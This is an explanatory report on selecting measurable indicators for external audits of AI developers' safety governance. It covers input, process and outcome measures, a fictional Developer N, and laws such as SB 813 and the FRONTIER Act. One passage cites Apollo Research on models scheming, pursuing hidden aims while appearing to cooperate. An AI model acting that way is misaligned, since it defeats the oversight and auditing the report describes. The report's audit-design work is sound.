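# Choosing measurable indicators for external audits of AI developers' safety governance

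## What an external audit of safety governance measures

An AI developer's safety governance is the people, powers, rules and routines it uses to decide what is safe enough to train, use internally or release. In an external audit, an outside party checks the developer's safety governance claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to others. Most writing on the subject concerns frontier developers, which are companies whose general-purpose models are no more than about a year behind the best. In a White House accord of September 2026, six large technology companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Evaluators told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standards yet exist for how they work with the companies, so an auditor working under the accord still has to choose what to measure.

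### What safety governance covers

Much of safety governance concerns who may approve the release of a new model, on what evidence, and who can stop it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's written safety framework, has sections on risk reports, outside review of those reports, and governance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one of the approval rules in an earlier version of the policy. Under that rule, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must both approve the risk report when a decision to proceed rests partly on an estimate of marginal risk (how much danger the company adds to what would exist without it).

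Governance also covers internal use. A company may use a model for its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and internal tools can have wider permissions than the public product. Information security protects research secrets, user data and, above all, model weights. These are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and a thief could copy them and run the model without the company's safeguards. Incident response covers who is told when something goes wrong, who can shut a system down, and whether anything changes afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the company's safety culture and how clearly it allocates responsibility.

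An auditor would like to know whether the company would hold back a profitable model if its safety staff objected. Nobody can observe that disposition directly, but the auditor can observe a rule that gives the staff a veto, the minutes of a meeting where they used it, or a launch date that moved. Each of these is an indicator, meaning an observable quantity or yes-or-no fact that serves as evidence about something nobody can observe directly. Insiders need such evidence too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a safety framework and nearly everybody else, including the company's own board and senior management.

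### Four activities that people call audits

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is assurance, meaning justified confidence that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. People also use the word much more loosely, for at least four different activities.

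The most familiar kind of external assessment is testing a model. Evaluators give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to find out what it can do, such as help with hacking, or how it tends to behave. The results describe one model under the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results reveal much beyond those conditions. Short access makes this harder. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although 20 or more are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators.

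A compliance review checks whether a company did what its own safety framework promised. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. (They prefer "review" to "audit" for voluntary assessments, since audits tend to be more formal and to give higher assurance.) Checking compliance alone can miss problems because a company can comply fully with a weak framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came closer to judging adequacy in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A compliance review might have recorded only that Anthropic had written the report it had committed to write, whereas METR used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research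 and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Certification covers a management system, meaning the standing policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle some kind of risk. Anthropic, for instance, is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The corresponding standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for classifying what AI audits look for, describes certification under this standard as depending on governance controls such as AI policies and internal organisation. Anthropic's page of voluntary commitments rightly lists its certifications apart from the outside testing of its models, since a certificate is no evidence of what any particular model can do.

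A rater may also assess companies without entering them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies against weighted criteria, one of which is whether the board has a committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. Scores on that criterion ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Such ratings allow comparison across an industry, which a review of a single company cannot provide. But when the rater uses only published documents, a zero may mean either that the company has no such committee or that it has not published anything about one.

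An audit of safety governance can draw on all four activities but differs from each. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) distinguishes governance audits from evaluations of AI systems and lists false confidence among the risks of auditing. Using the word "audit" loosely can create that false confidence, as when a reader learns that a company "passed an audit" and mistakes a finding about paperwork for a finding about a model.

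### From inputs to outcomes

To choose among indicators, an auditor needs an account of how they relate to each other, and a good one comes from health care. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian 1966, reprinted 2005) sorts methods for judging care by whether they examine structure, process or outcome. Structure is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, administration and money. Process is the care itself, for example whether the doctor took a full history and had good grounds for the treatment. Outcome is the result for the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

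The systematic review *Primary care team and its association with quality of care* traces the structure–process–outcome scheme to the "input–process–output" of industrial manufacturing. For a company, "input" is a plainer word than "structure". An input indicator measures what the institution has, such as staff, budget, computing power, authority and written policy. A process indicator measures whether people carried out a required activity, on time and as specified. An outcome indicator measures results, which may be harm, incidents, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) or test results used as proxies for them.

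For decisions to release a model, a written rule that no model ships without a safety officer's signature is an input. The share of last year's releases that the officer signed before launch, with the required tests complete, is a process measure. The number of serious harms that investigators later traced to released models is an outcome. The rule is meant to lead to signatures, and the signatures are meant to lead to fewer harms, provided the officer reads the evidence and sometimes refuses to sign. Either step can fail. The officer may sign every release without scrutiny, or may carefully review tests that miss the danger.

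Donabedian thought the boundaries between structure, process and outcome were blurred, and described an unbroken chain in which each end becomes the means to a further one. For example, a finished test for dangerous capabilities is an end for the people who ran it and a means for whoever decides on release. He considered structure fairly concrete and accessible, but its relation to process and outcome "often not well established". He found judgements of process less stable and less final than measures of outcome, though perhaps closer to the question of whether doctors practise medicine properly. Outcomes remain "the ultimate validators", but some take decades to appear, many depend on things other than the care, and a bad result is not enough to identify what went wrong. These limits also apply to AI developers, who have a more severe shortage of cases, since a hospital can compare results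 across a great many patients while a developer may release only a handful of models a year.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Engineers in the chemical and oil industries sort safety indicators differently, into leading and lagging ones. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a British safety regulator, set out this distinction in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). Leading indicators come from routine checks that key activities are going ahead as intended, while lagging indicators come from incidents and other failures. HSE recommends one of each for every critical control, because a company that relies on failure data alone learns of a weakness only after something has gone wrong.

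In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), Hopkins sorted HSE's own examples into three types and found that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators does not always match the distinction between indicators of inputs or processes and indicators of outcomes. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical equivalents for a system that monitors for harmful requests.

| Type of indicator | Example from a chemical plant | Equivalent at an AI developer | Under HSE's formal definition | If "leading" means input and "lagging" means outcome |
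|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on schedule | Share of monitor tests done on schedule | Unclassified | Leading |
| B. Failures that the activity uncovers | Share of alarms that fail in testing | Share of planted harmful requests that the monitor misses | Leading | Lagging |
| C. Failures in use | Alarms that fail in operation | Real harmful requests that the monitor misses | Lagging | Lagging |

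Type B is hard to classify. A monitor that misses planted requests has failed, so its miss rate is a result rather than an activity. Yet the company learns the rate through routine testing, possibly before anyone is harmed. (Hopkins calls type A an input measure, but in Donabedian's terms it is a process measure, which adds to the confusion.) Hopkins concludes that the labels matter little as long as the indicator measures how well the controls work. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, likewise wants indicators to go beyond the time dimension.

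Hopkins replaces the labels with a question more useful to an auditor: did enough countable events occur in the period to give a meaningful rate? If so, failures in use are the best thing to count because they are closest to the accident itself. If not, the auditor moves back through the chain of precursors, but only far enough to find something countable.

The events counted must also relate to the hazard being audited. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average, but its losses of containment, such as spills, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, vehicle accidents and the like, which have little to do with whether a refinery will explode. Similarly, a drop in complaints about an AI model's wrong answers would be weak evidence that its weights are better protected from theft.

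### Why a sound test of one model is not enough

An indicator can also be accurate but cover too little of the company. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that they concentrate on technical systems, often just models, with comparatively little attention to risk governance or safety culture. They warn of what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one component.

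An audit that examines only a model can understate the developer's risk in four ways. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may examine the flagship but miss a riskier internal or customer-specific version ("portfolio blindness"). The company may loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model, which makes the audit's finding out of date ("configuration drift"). Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still contribute to the harm inside software that chains many steps. And a company may guard its public interface well but its training infrastructure badly, so that a thief who copies the weights bypasses the safeguards that the auditor tested. Such an audit can also overstate risk, since strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies.

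One proposal is for auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because a company may have used computing power it cannot account for on an unannounced training run. Knowledge of governance, such as who wrote a document and under what incentives, helps auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence.

Brundage and colleagues reason mostly from how AI companies operate, not from a record of failed audits, though they note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. They concede that a company-wide audit is hard to achieve and that a standard method for combining the findings still needs research, and they do not show that governance indicators predict safety better than model tests do. Some of the co-authors also work at organisations that carry out or promote such audits. The narrower claim, that a sound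 test of one model does not show that the company manages safety well, needs very little data, because the company may never have tested its other models, or may have read the result and launched anyway.

### Developer N

Developer N, a fictional company used here to illustrate the auditor's choice, has 2,000 employees and counts 160 of them (8 per cent) as safety staff. In a year it makes 6 model releases and records 240 safety-gate decisions. A safety gate is a point at which somebody must decide whether a model may go on to the next stage of training, internal use or release. The company logged 8 serious incidents two years ago and 4 last year.

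The 160 safety staff are an input. An auditor could confirm the number quickly from payroll records, apart from some disagreement over whom to count. But the number is only distantly related to safety, since those 160 people may have no say in any release.

An auditor can use the 240 gate decisions to calculate a process measure called the exception rate, which is the share of cases in which somebody skipped, delayed or overrode a required control. With this many decisions, one more exception raises the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. But the auditor is relying on the company's own records, and an institution's records can be badly wrong. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist had reported an overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of the relevant tissue samples, while an outside check put the true figure at 5 to 8 per cent.

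The fall from 8 incidents to 4 is the figure outsiders would most like to understand, and the hardest to interpret. The counts are so small that one more incident would have raised last year's by a quarter, and they omit any theft that nobody noticed. The controls may have improved, but it's also possible that staff reported less, managers narrowed the definition of "serious", or the company was lucky. HSE observes that chance alone often decides whether a failure ends in a minor event or a catastrophe. Some of last year's incidents may also have resulted from decisions made the year before, and some of last year's bad decisions may not have caused incidents yet.

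Whistleblower protection would help with part of this. Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that the stronger such protection is, the more an absence of complaints is evidence that no flagrant violations occurred. But it doesn't help with harm that the company's own staff have missed. The auditor can therefore establish the number of safety staff quickly but learn little about safety from it. The most important figure is how often Developer N causes or nearly causes serious harm, and last year's figure is based on four events that the company chose to log.

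## Turning a safety claim into criteria an auditor can test

Which of Developer N's figures matters most depends on what someone wants to know, so an auditor starts with a claim and works out what evidence would disprove it.

### From a claim to evidence against it

Suppose an insurer is deciding whether to cover Developer N for damage its models cause to other people. Developer N states on its website that it "does not release models without adequate safeguards". Before choosing any indicators, the auditor writes down who will rely on the audit (the insurer), which claim they will rely on (that statement, applied to last year's releases) and what would refute it (a single release that lacked adequate safeguards). A different reader would need a different claim. For example, a government worried about stolen model weights would learn little from an audit of releases, because a thief can take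 a model that the company never released.

Developer N made only 6 releases last year, so the auditor can examine all of them. But the auditor can't identify a counterexample until someone defines the claim's terms. "Release" might mean only a public launch, or it might include a preview for three customers. "Adequate" is a bigger problem, because if the company can apply it to whatever safeguards a model had, no evidence could count against the claim. The auditor can replace the claim with five narrower ones.

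| Sub-claim about last year's releases | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Every model version that outside users could reach had passed a release gate. | Server or billing records show a version in use that has no gate decision. |
| 2. Before each release, staff tested that version for every danger listed in the company's safety framework. | A test is missing, is dated after launch, or used an earlier version that differed in ways that matter. |
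| 3. The safeguards met a pass mark that the company had set before it saw the results. | A result fell short, or the pass mark moved after the results came in. |
| 4. Whoever approved the release had the results and the power to refuse. | The approval predates the results, or a launch went ahead despite a refusal. |
| 5. The safeguards stayed in place after launch. | A configuration log shows that someone loosened a filter without a new gate decision. |

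Most of these are claims about process, though the third also depends on a test result used as a proxy for an outcome, and the fourth on an input (the power to refuse). Evidence for the first has to come from outside the safety team, because a release that bypassed the gate would not appear in the gate records. It would probably appear in the finance department's billing records.

The original claim is true only if all five sub-claims are true, so it is harder to verify than it appears from the table. If the auditor is 95 per cent confident in each sub-claim, and the chances of error are independent, the confidence in all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in the original claim, the auditor needs about 99 per cent confidence in each sub-claim.

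Even if the auditor were fully confident in all five sub-claims, the audit would establish only compliance, in Homewood and colleagues' sense, because Developer N may have set a lenient pass mark. The insurer also needs a judgement of whether the pass mark is strict enough, and the auditor should either provide one or state plainly that the audit does not.

### Tests for a suitable criterion

Accountants have long had to decide when criteria are good enough to audit against. ISAE 3000, a standard issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers assurance on matters other than historical financial statements, such as a company's emissions. Under it, an auditor should accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and will be available to the intended users. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

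A vague criterion for Developer N would be "The company maintains safeguards appropriate to the risks of its models." A precise one would be "Before launch, testers who did not build the safeguards make 500 attempts from a list fixed in advance to get the model's help with biological weapons, and no more than 5 attempts succeed under a written scoring rule."

| Characteristic | What it requires | Vague criterion | Precise criterion |
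|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps the intended users decide. | Weak. The subject is right, but a "yes" gives the insurer little to go on. | Partly met. It bears on one kind of loss. |
| Completeness | The criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. | Not met. It names no risks, so nobody can tell what is missing. | Not met. It omits cyberattacks, stolen weights and changes after launch. |
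| Reliability | Different auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. | Not met. Two auditors can disagree about "appropriate". | Met, if the scoring rule settles borderline answers. |
| Neutrality | The criteria are free from bias. | Doubtful. Managers may fill in the meaning that suits them. | Depends on who wrote the list and chose the number 5. |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the criteria. | Weak. It reads easily, but readers will take different things from it. | Met, if the insurer can learn what the list and the scoring rule contain. |

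The precise criterion is much better on reliability, but precision does nothing for completeness and only exposes the question of neutrality. Developer N could pass this test on every release and still lose its weights to a thief. The remedy is a set of criteria, one for each serious danger, with the reasons for each pass mark written down where somebody can challenge them. (Some dangers resist this treatment, since the criteria that auditors can check most consistently are often not the ones that matter most.)

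The access requirement is a problem in AI because a full list of test requests would help people who want to defeat the safeguards. The insurer may have to settle for a description of the list and the auditor's statement that the list matches it.

### Regulating technology, performance or management

If the auditor applies a public rule, the rule limits what they can check. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage of a company's activity at which the regulator steps in.

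Technology-based rules specify the equipment or methods a company must use. For example, a rule might require an AI developer to keep model weights on hardware that blocks large outward transfers. The auditor checks that the hardware is installed and switched on, but this doesn't directly test whether a skilled thief could get around it.

Performance-based rules set a result and let the company choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse at least 99 per cent of a defined class of harmful requests. The auditor can measure that rate or repeat the company's measurement. This gives more direct evidence of safety, provided the defined class resembles what attackers will try.

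Management-based rules require a company to plan. Under food safety rules in many countries, for example, a processor must identify the points at which contamination could enter, set limits at those points and monitor them. The regulator doesn't dictate the points. An AI developer under such a rule studies its own risks, writes a framework and follows it. The auditor checks that the framework exists, contains the required parts and matches what staff did.

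Coglianese and Lazer argued that management-based rules suit industries where companies differ too much for one prescribed technology and where regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. Developers use different safeguards and change them within months, so a prescribed technology would soon be out of date. Results are also hard to measure. The British government's AI Security Institute, one of the best-equipped testers in the world, considers the science too new for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it thinks they can verify companies' claims and give companies an incentive to try harder. A performance rule for catastrophic risk would require a measurement that the institute doesn't think anyone can yet make with confidence.

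The weakness of management-based rules is that a company may write plans it doesn't follow. Coglianese and Lazer observed that such rules work better when the company's interests overlap with the public's. A food processor that poisons its customers will lose business. An AI developer would also suffer from a catastrophe, but most of the victims might be people who never did business with it, so the overlap is smaller. This is a reason to have an auditor check whether the company follows its plans, and to let the auditor report that a plan is poor.

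### Outcomes set by government, checked by licensed companies

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would decide what outcomes are acceptable, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete for clients and devise their own methods for achieving those outcomes. A regulator would lose its licence if its clients failed to achieve them.

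The argument for private regulators is that they could pay for experts in frontier models, whom governments struggle to hire. They could also revise their methods as fast as the models change, while detailed government rules take years to write. Elected governments would still decide how much risk the public bears, which they would not under self-regulation. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing bad outcomes.

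California's SB 813 began close to this model. An early version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over harm from a certified model would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the plaintiff could have tried to rebut this. The legislature dropped both the certification scheme and the presumption.

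The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply this idea at the federal level. As introduced, the bill would license "independent verification organisations" (IVOs) and require each applicant to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, much as Hadfield and Clark envisaged. The government would revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the failing and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps also a reason to pad their reports with every defect they can think of.

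Whether such a threat would work depends on how soon bad verification shows up. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose, for illustration, that each client of a careless verifier has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing such a catastrophe, and that careful verification halves that chance. If each verifier has five clients, the careless one has about a 60 per cent chance of no catastrophes over ten years and the careful one about 78 per cent, so a government that waited for catastrophes could hardly tell them apart.

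The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This lets the government act before anyone dies, but it requires verifiers to estimate the probabilities, and two competent verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten. Judged by ISAE 3000, the standard is highly relevant but not very reliable. Until estimates improve, management-based criteria are a better core for an audit. Auditors can add performance tests wherever they can measure a narrower result, such as a filter's miss rate.

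### What auditors judge under current laws and standards

Most existing instruments rely on management-based criteria. California's two audit laws of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, both define a covered AI audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for designating auditors as IVOs. Applicants will propose their own metrics and methods, and no developer has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and gives 1 January as its starting date. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law will be relevant but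 not conclusive evidence.

An earlier draft of the law included two sets of standards that the final law omits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have created minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum. Auditors could have used the advanced standards to judge how good a developer's safety was.

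From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A registered auditor's report must describe whether the company implemented and followed its internal safety standards, so far as they fall within the audit's scope, and must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting rules by following their profession's attestation standards, so some AI audits will use tests much like those in ISAE 3000.

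These laws connect with California's earlier SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. On a natural reading, the controls that carry out the framework are "necessary for compliance with state law", so a covered audit would include them. The auditor would then draw much of its criteria from the company's own promises.

New York's RAISE Act also centres on a published safety framework and duties to report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, groups the RAISE Act with SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 as state frontier-safety statutes closely related to the federal bill.

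The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet duties under the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter has stronger substantive requirements than the California laws. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, assess each model against it, assign responsibility and resources for managing risk, and in most cases have outside evaluators test the model. They must also regularly review whether they have followed their framework and whether it is adequate, but they carry out this review themselves, and the outside evaluators mostly test models.

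| Instrument | What an auditor or outside assessor would judge | Kind of criteria | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Model risks and safeguards; the company reviews its own framework | Mostly process, with inputs (responsibility, resources) and test results | Voluntary; the underlying duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
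| California SB 813 | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law | Mostly process; IVOs propose the metrics | In force from 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028; no duty to undergo an audit |
| California AB 1405 | Whether the company followed its own safety standards | Process | Binds auditors from 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Whether the company follows its published framework | Process | Binds large developers from 1 January 2027 |
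| White House accord | Internal controls, with an outside auditor and a board committee | Inputs and process | Voluntary pledge of 29 September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a system for managing AI risk exists and works as the standard requires | Inputs and process | Voluntary; published December 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act bill, as introduced | Compliance for large developers; adequacy as well for very large ones | Process for compliance; process and expected outcomes for adequacy | Not law |

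None of the instruments in force makes actual harm the main criterion, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the furthest from doing so. An organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and may leave out controls listed in the standard's annex if it justifies the omission. A certificate can therefore be accurate even if it doesn't cover the release of frontier models.

The FRONTIER Act is the only one in the table that would legally require outsiders to judge both compliance and adequacy. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual independent audit of whether they complied with their frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an IVO to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring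 and mitigation were adequate.

By early September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction as H.R. 9925 on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. The original text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on these subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, and that the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. For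 now, auditors can use the bill as a source of ideas about criteria, but it is not a mandate.

### When the company writes the claim

Because the law settles so little, some evaluators and developers propose starting with what companies already say about themselves. Apollo Research wants third parties either to assess a frontier model's training directly or to verify the developer's own safety claims. Assessors would look at intermediate versions of the model, the environments and reward signals used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo argues that testing only the final version is not enough to assess scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. So if Developer N claimed that its latest model does not scheme, the auditor would ask what turned up during training. The auditor would also ask what the staff did about it, which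 concerns governance as much as the model.

Industry accepts the general approach. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists confirming such claims as one use of third-party assessment. When an audit starts from claims, the auditor does not have to wait for an agreed standard, and the scope is clear. A company that has made a definite statement also finds it harder to explain away a bad result.

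A company that writes its own safety claims also decides what an auditor will test. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, said of AI companies in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that "They kind of write their own rules." Developer N could replace its broad claim with "We test every flagship model for biological risk before public launch". If two of its six releases were flagships, an auditor could confirm the new claim without looking at the other four. Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks may encourage narrow claims like this, because a company can then be penalised for breaking an ambitious promise.

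AB 1405 would not expose the change, because the auditor must disclose only unassessed matters within the scope, and Developer N's other four releases would be outside it. The FRONTIER Act bill has a better remedy. A federal official would set the minimum that a framework must cover, including security for model weights, incident response and decisions about internal use. Companies would still write the details, but they could no longer leave out a subject altogether.

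Without such a law, an auditor can do something similar by agreeing on the list of claims with the audit's users before the company proposes its own. The insurer would ask for claims about all six releases and about changes made after launch. Developer N might refuse to make some of these claims, perhaps for good reasons, but the auditor can report the refusals alongside the results. If the company will claim only that it tests its flagships, the insurer learns that it won't make the same claim about its other releases.

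## Measuring inputs: people, money, authority and written rules

Developer N's claim about its releases depended partly on an input, the approver's power to refuse them. Inputs are usually the easiest indicators for auditors to collect, because most of them are documented.

### Existence, capacity and authority

For each input, the auditor should ask whether it exists, whether it has enough resources to work, and what it can make other people do. Suppose Developer N has a safety committee of seven experts, supported by four analysts. The committee exists, with a charter and minutes, and its members have the time and knowledge to read the evidence. But the charter only allows it to "advise" the chief executive, who could launch a model even if all seven members objected. An auditor who asks only whether the company has a safety committee will miss this.

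The table gives a workable definition of each main input indicator. Other definitions are possible, but the auditor needs to choose one before asking the company for data.

| Indicator | What to count, and when | What proves it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Full-time-equivalent staff working on catastrophic risk ÷ all employees, averaged over 12 month-ends | Payroll, job descriptions, interviews with a sample | Skill, influence and turnover |
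| Safety computing power | Chip-hours that safety projects used ÷ all chip-hours the company used, in the same quarter | Logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips | Refused requests; whether the research was useful |
| Reporting line | Managers between the head of safety and the chief executive, on the audit date | Organisation chart, checked against who sets the head's pay | Informal influence |
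| Power to stop a release | Last year's releases that needed a safety official's consent ÷ all releases; list of people who could overrule a refusal | Charter, permission settings in the launch software, interviews | Whether the official would dare to refuse |
| Board oversight | Last year's releases that needed a board vote under company rules ÷ all releases | Board rules and dated minutes | Whether directors understood what they read |
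| Internal audit | Safety controls whose records internal auditors can open without a manager's permission ÷ all safety controls, on the audit date | Audit charter and a live test of access | Whether the auditors look, and what they understand |
| Whistleblower protection | Current staff and last year's leavers whose contracts let them raise safety concerns outside the company ÷ all such people | Signed contracts and exit agreements | Fear of informal retaliation |
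| Written framework | Commitments that name a trigger, an action and a responsible person ÷ all commitments, in the version in force on a stated date | Archived copies of every version | Whether the commitments are strict, and whether anyone follows them |

### Counting safety staff

Developer N's 160 safety staff are 8 per cent of its 2,000 employees, but the company could defend several other figures. Suppose 70 of the 160 deal with spam and fraud, 30 divide their time equally between catastrophic risk and product work, and 60 work on catastrophic risk full-time. The full-time equivalent is then 60 + 15 = 75 people, or 3.75 per cent. Adding 500 contractors to the denominator brings this down to 3 per cent, while dividing the original 160 by the company's 1,000 technical staff gives 16 per cent. None of these figures is false, but comparing one developer's 16 per cent with another's 3 per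 cent would be meaningless. (A company that wants a higher share can also relabel people.)

The date of the count also affects the result. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved "dozens" of employees to safety, safeguards and alignment and would move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. If Developer N moved 100 people into safety work for the last six weeks of the year, the count on 31 December would be 260 people, or 13 per cent, while the average over the year would be about 172, or 8.6 per cent.

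Headcount can also stay steady while a company loses experienced people. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned that May. A company that replaced all ten with new graduates would report the same number of staff, so the auditor should ask about departures as well.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

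For a frontier developer, the most important part of the safety budget may be computing power, or "compute", because researchers can't run large experiments without it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

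Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that the team promised this share never received anything close to it, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024. The anonymous sources disagreed about when the problems began, but all agreed on the shortfall. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent.

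It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company never clearly defined the 20 per cent. One source told Kahn that the team did not know whether the figure meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

These readings promise very different amounts of compute. Suppose Developer N makes the same promise when it has 10,000 chips, then uses 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 chips over the next four years, or 150,000 chip-years. If the promise means 20 per cent of the original stock in every year, safety researchers get 2,000 chips for four years, or 8,000 chip-years, which is 5.3 per cent of the compute the company used. If it means 5 per cent of the original stock a year, they get 2,000 chip-years, or 1.3 per cent. If most of the compute is to come in the fourth year, an auditor who checks after three years can't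 say the company has broken its promise.

The recipient also became less clear. In a 2024 reply to U.S. senators, OpenAI described its commitment as allocating at least 20 per cent of the compute it had secured "to AI safety over a multi-year period", without mentioning the team. On that reading, work by any safety researcher could count, and the four years would not end until July 2027. An auditor could have avoided most of this ambiguity by asking at the start for a quarterly amount, a named recipient and a list of refused requests. The refusals may be the most revealing, because they show what the company did when safety research competed with other uses for the same chips.

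But even good compute records would not have shown one of the team's problems. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's compute allocation. He stopped working at the company after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, though he did not formally leave until May 2024.

### Who can stop a release

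An auditor can find out who has authority over releases by asking what would have happened if the head of safety had refused to approve a recent launch. The answer should match both the company's rules and its launch software. If engineers can release a model without the head of safety's electronic approval, the veto works only if they choose to respect it.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and any development or release plans that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision afterwards, except in marginal-risk cases, where they must approve the report. An auditor would therefore record that the board is informed of ordinary decisions but does not approve them. Version 3.0 does not settle what happens if the chief executive and the officer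 disagree, so the auditor would also ask who can dismiss the officer. GovAI suggests requiring the board's approval for any model above a certain capability level, which it considers a relatively small burden.
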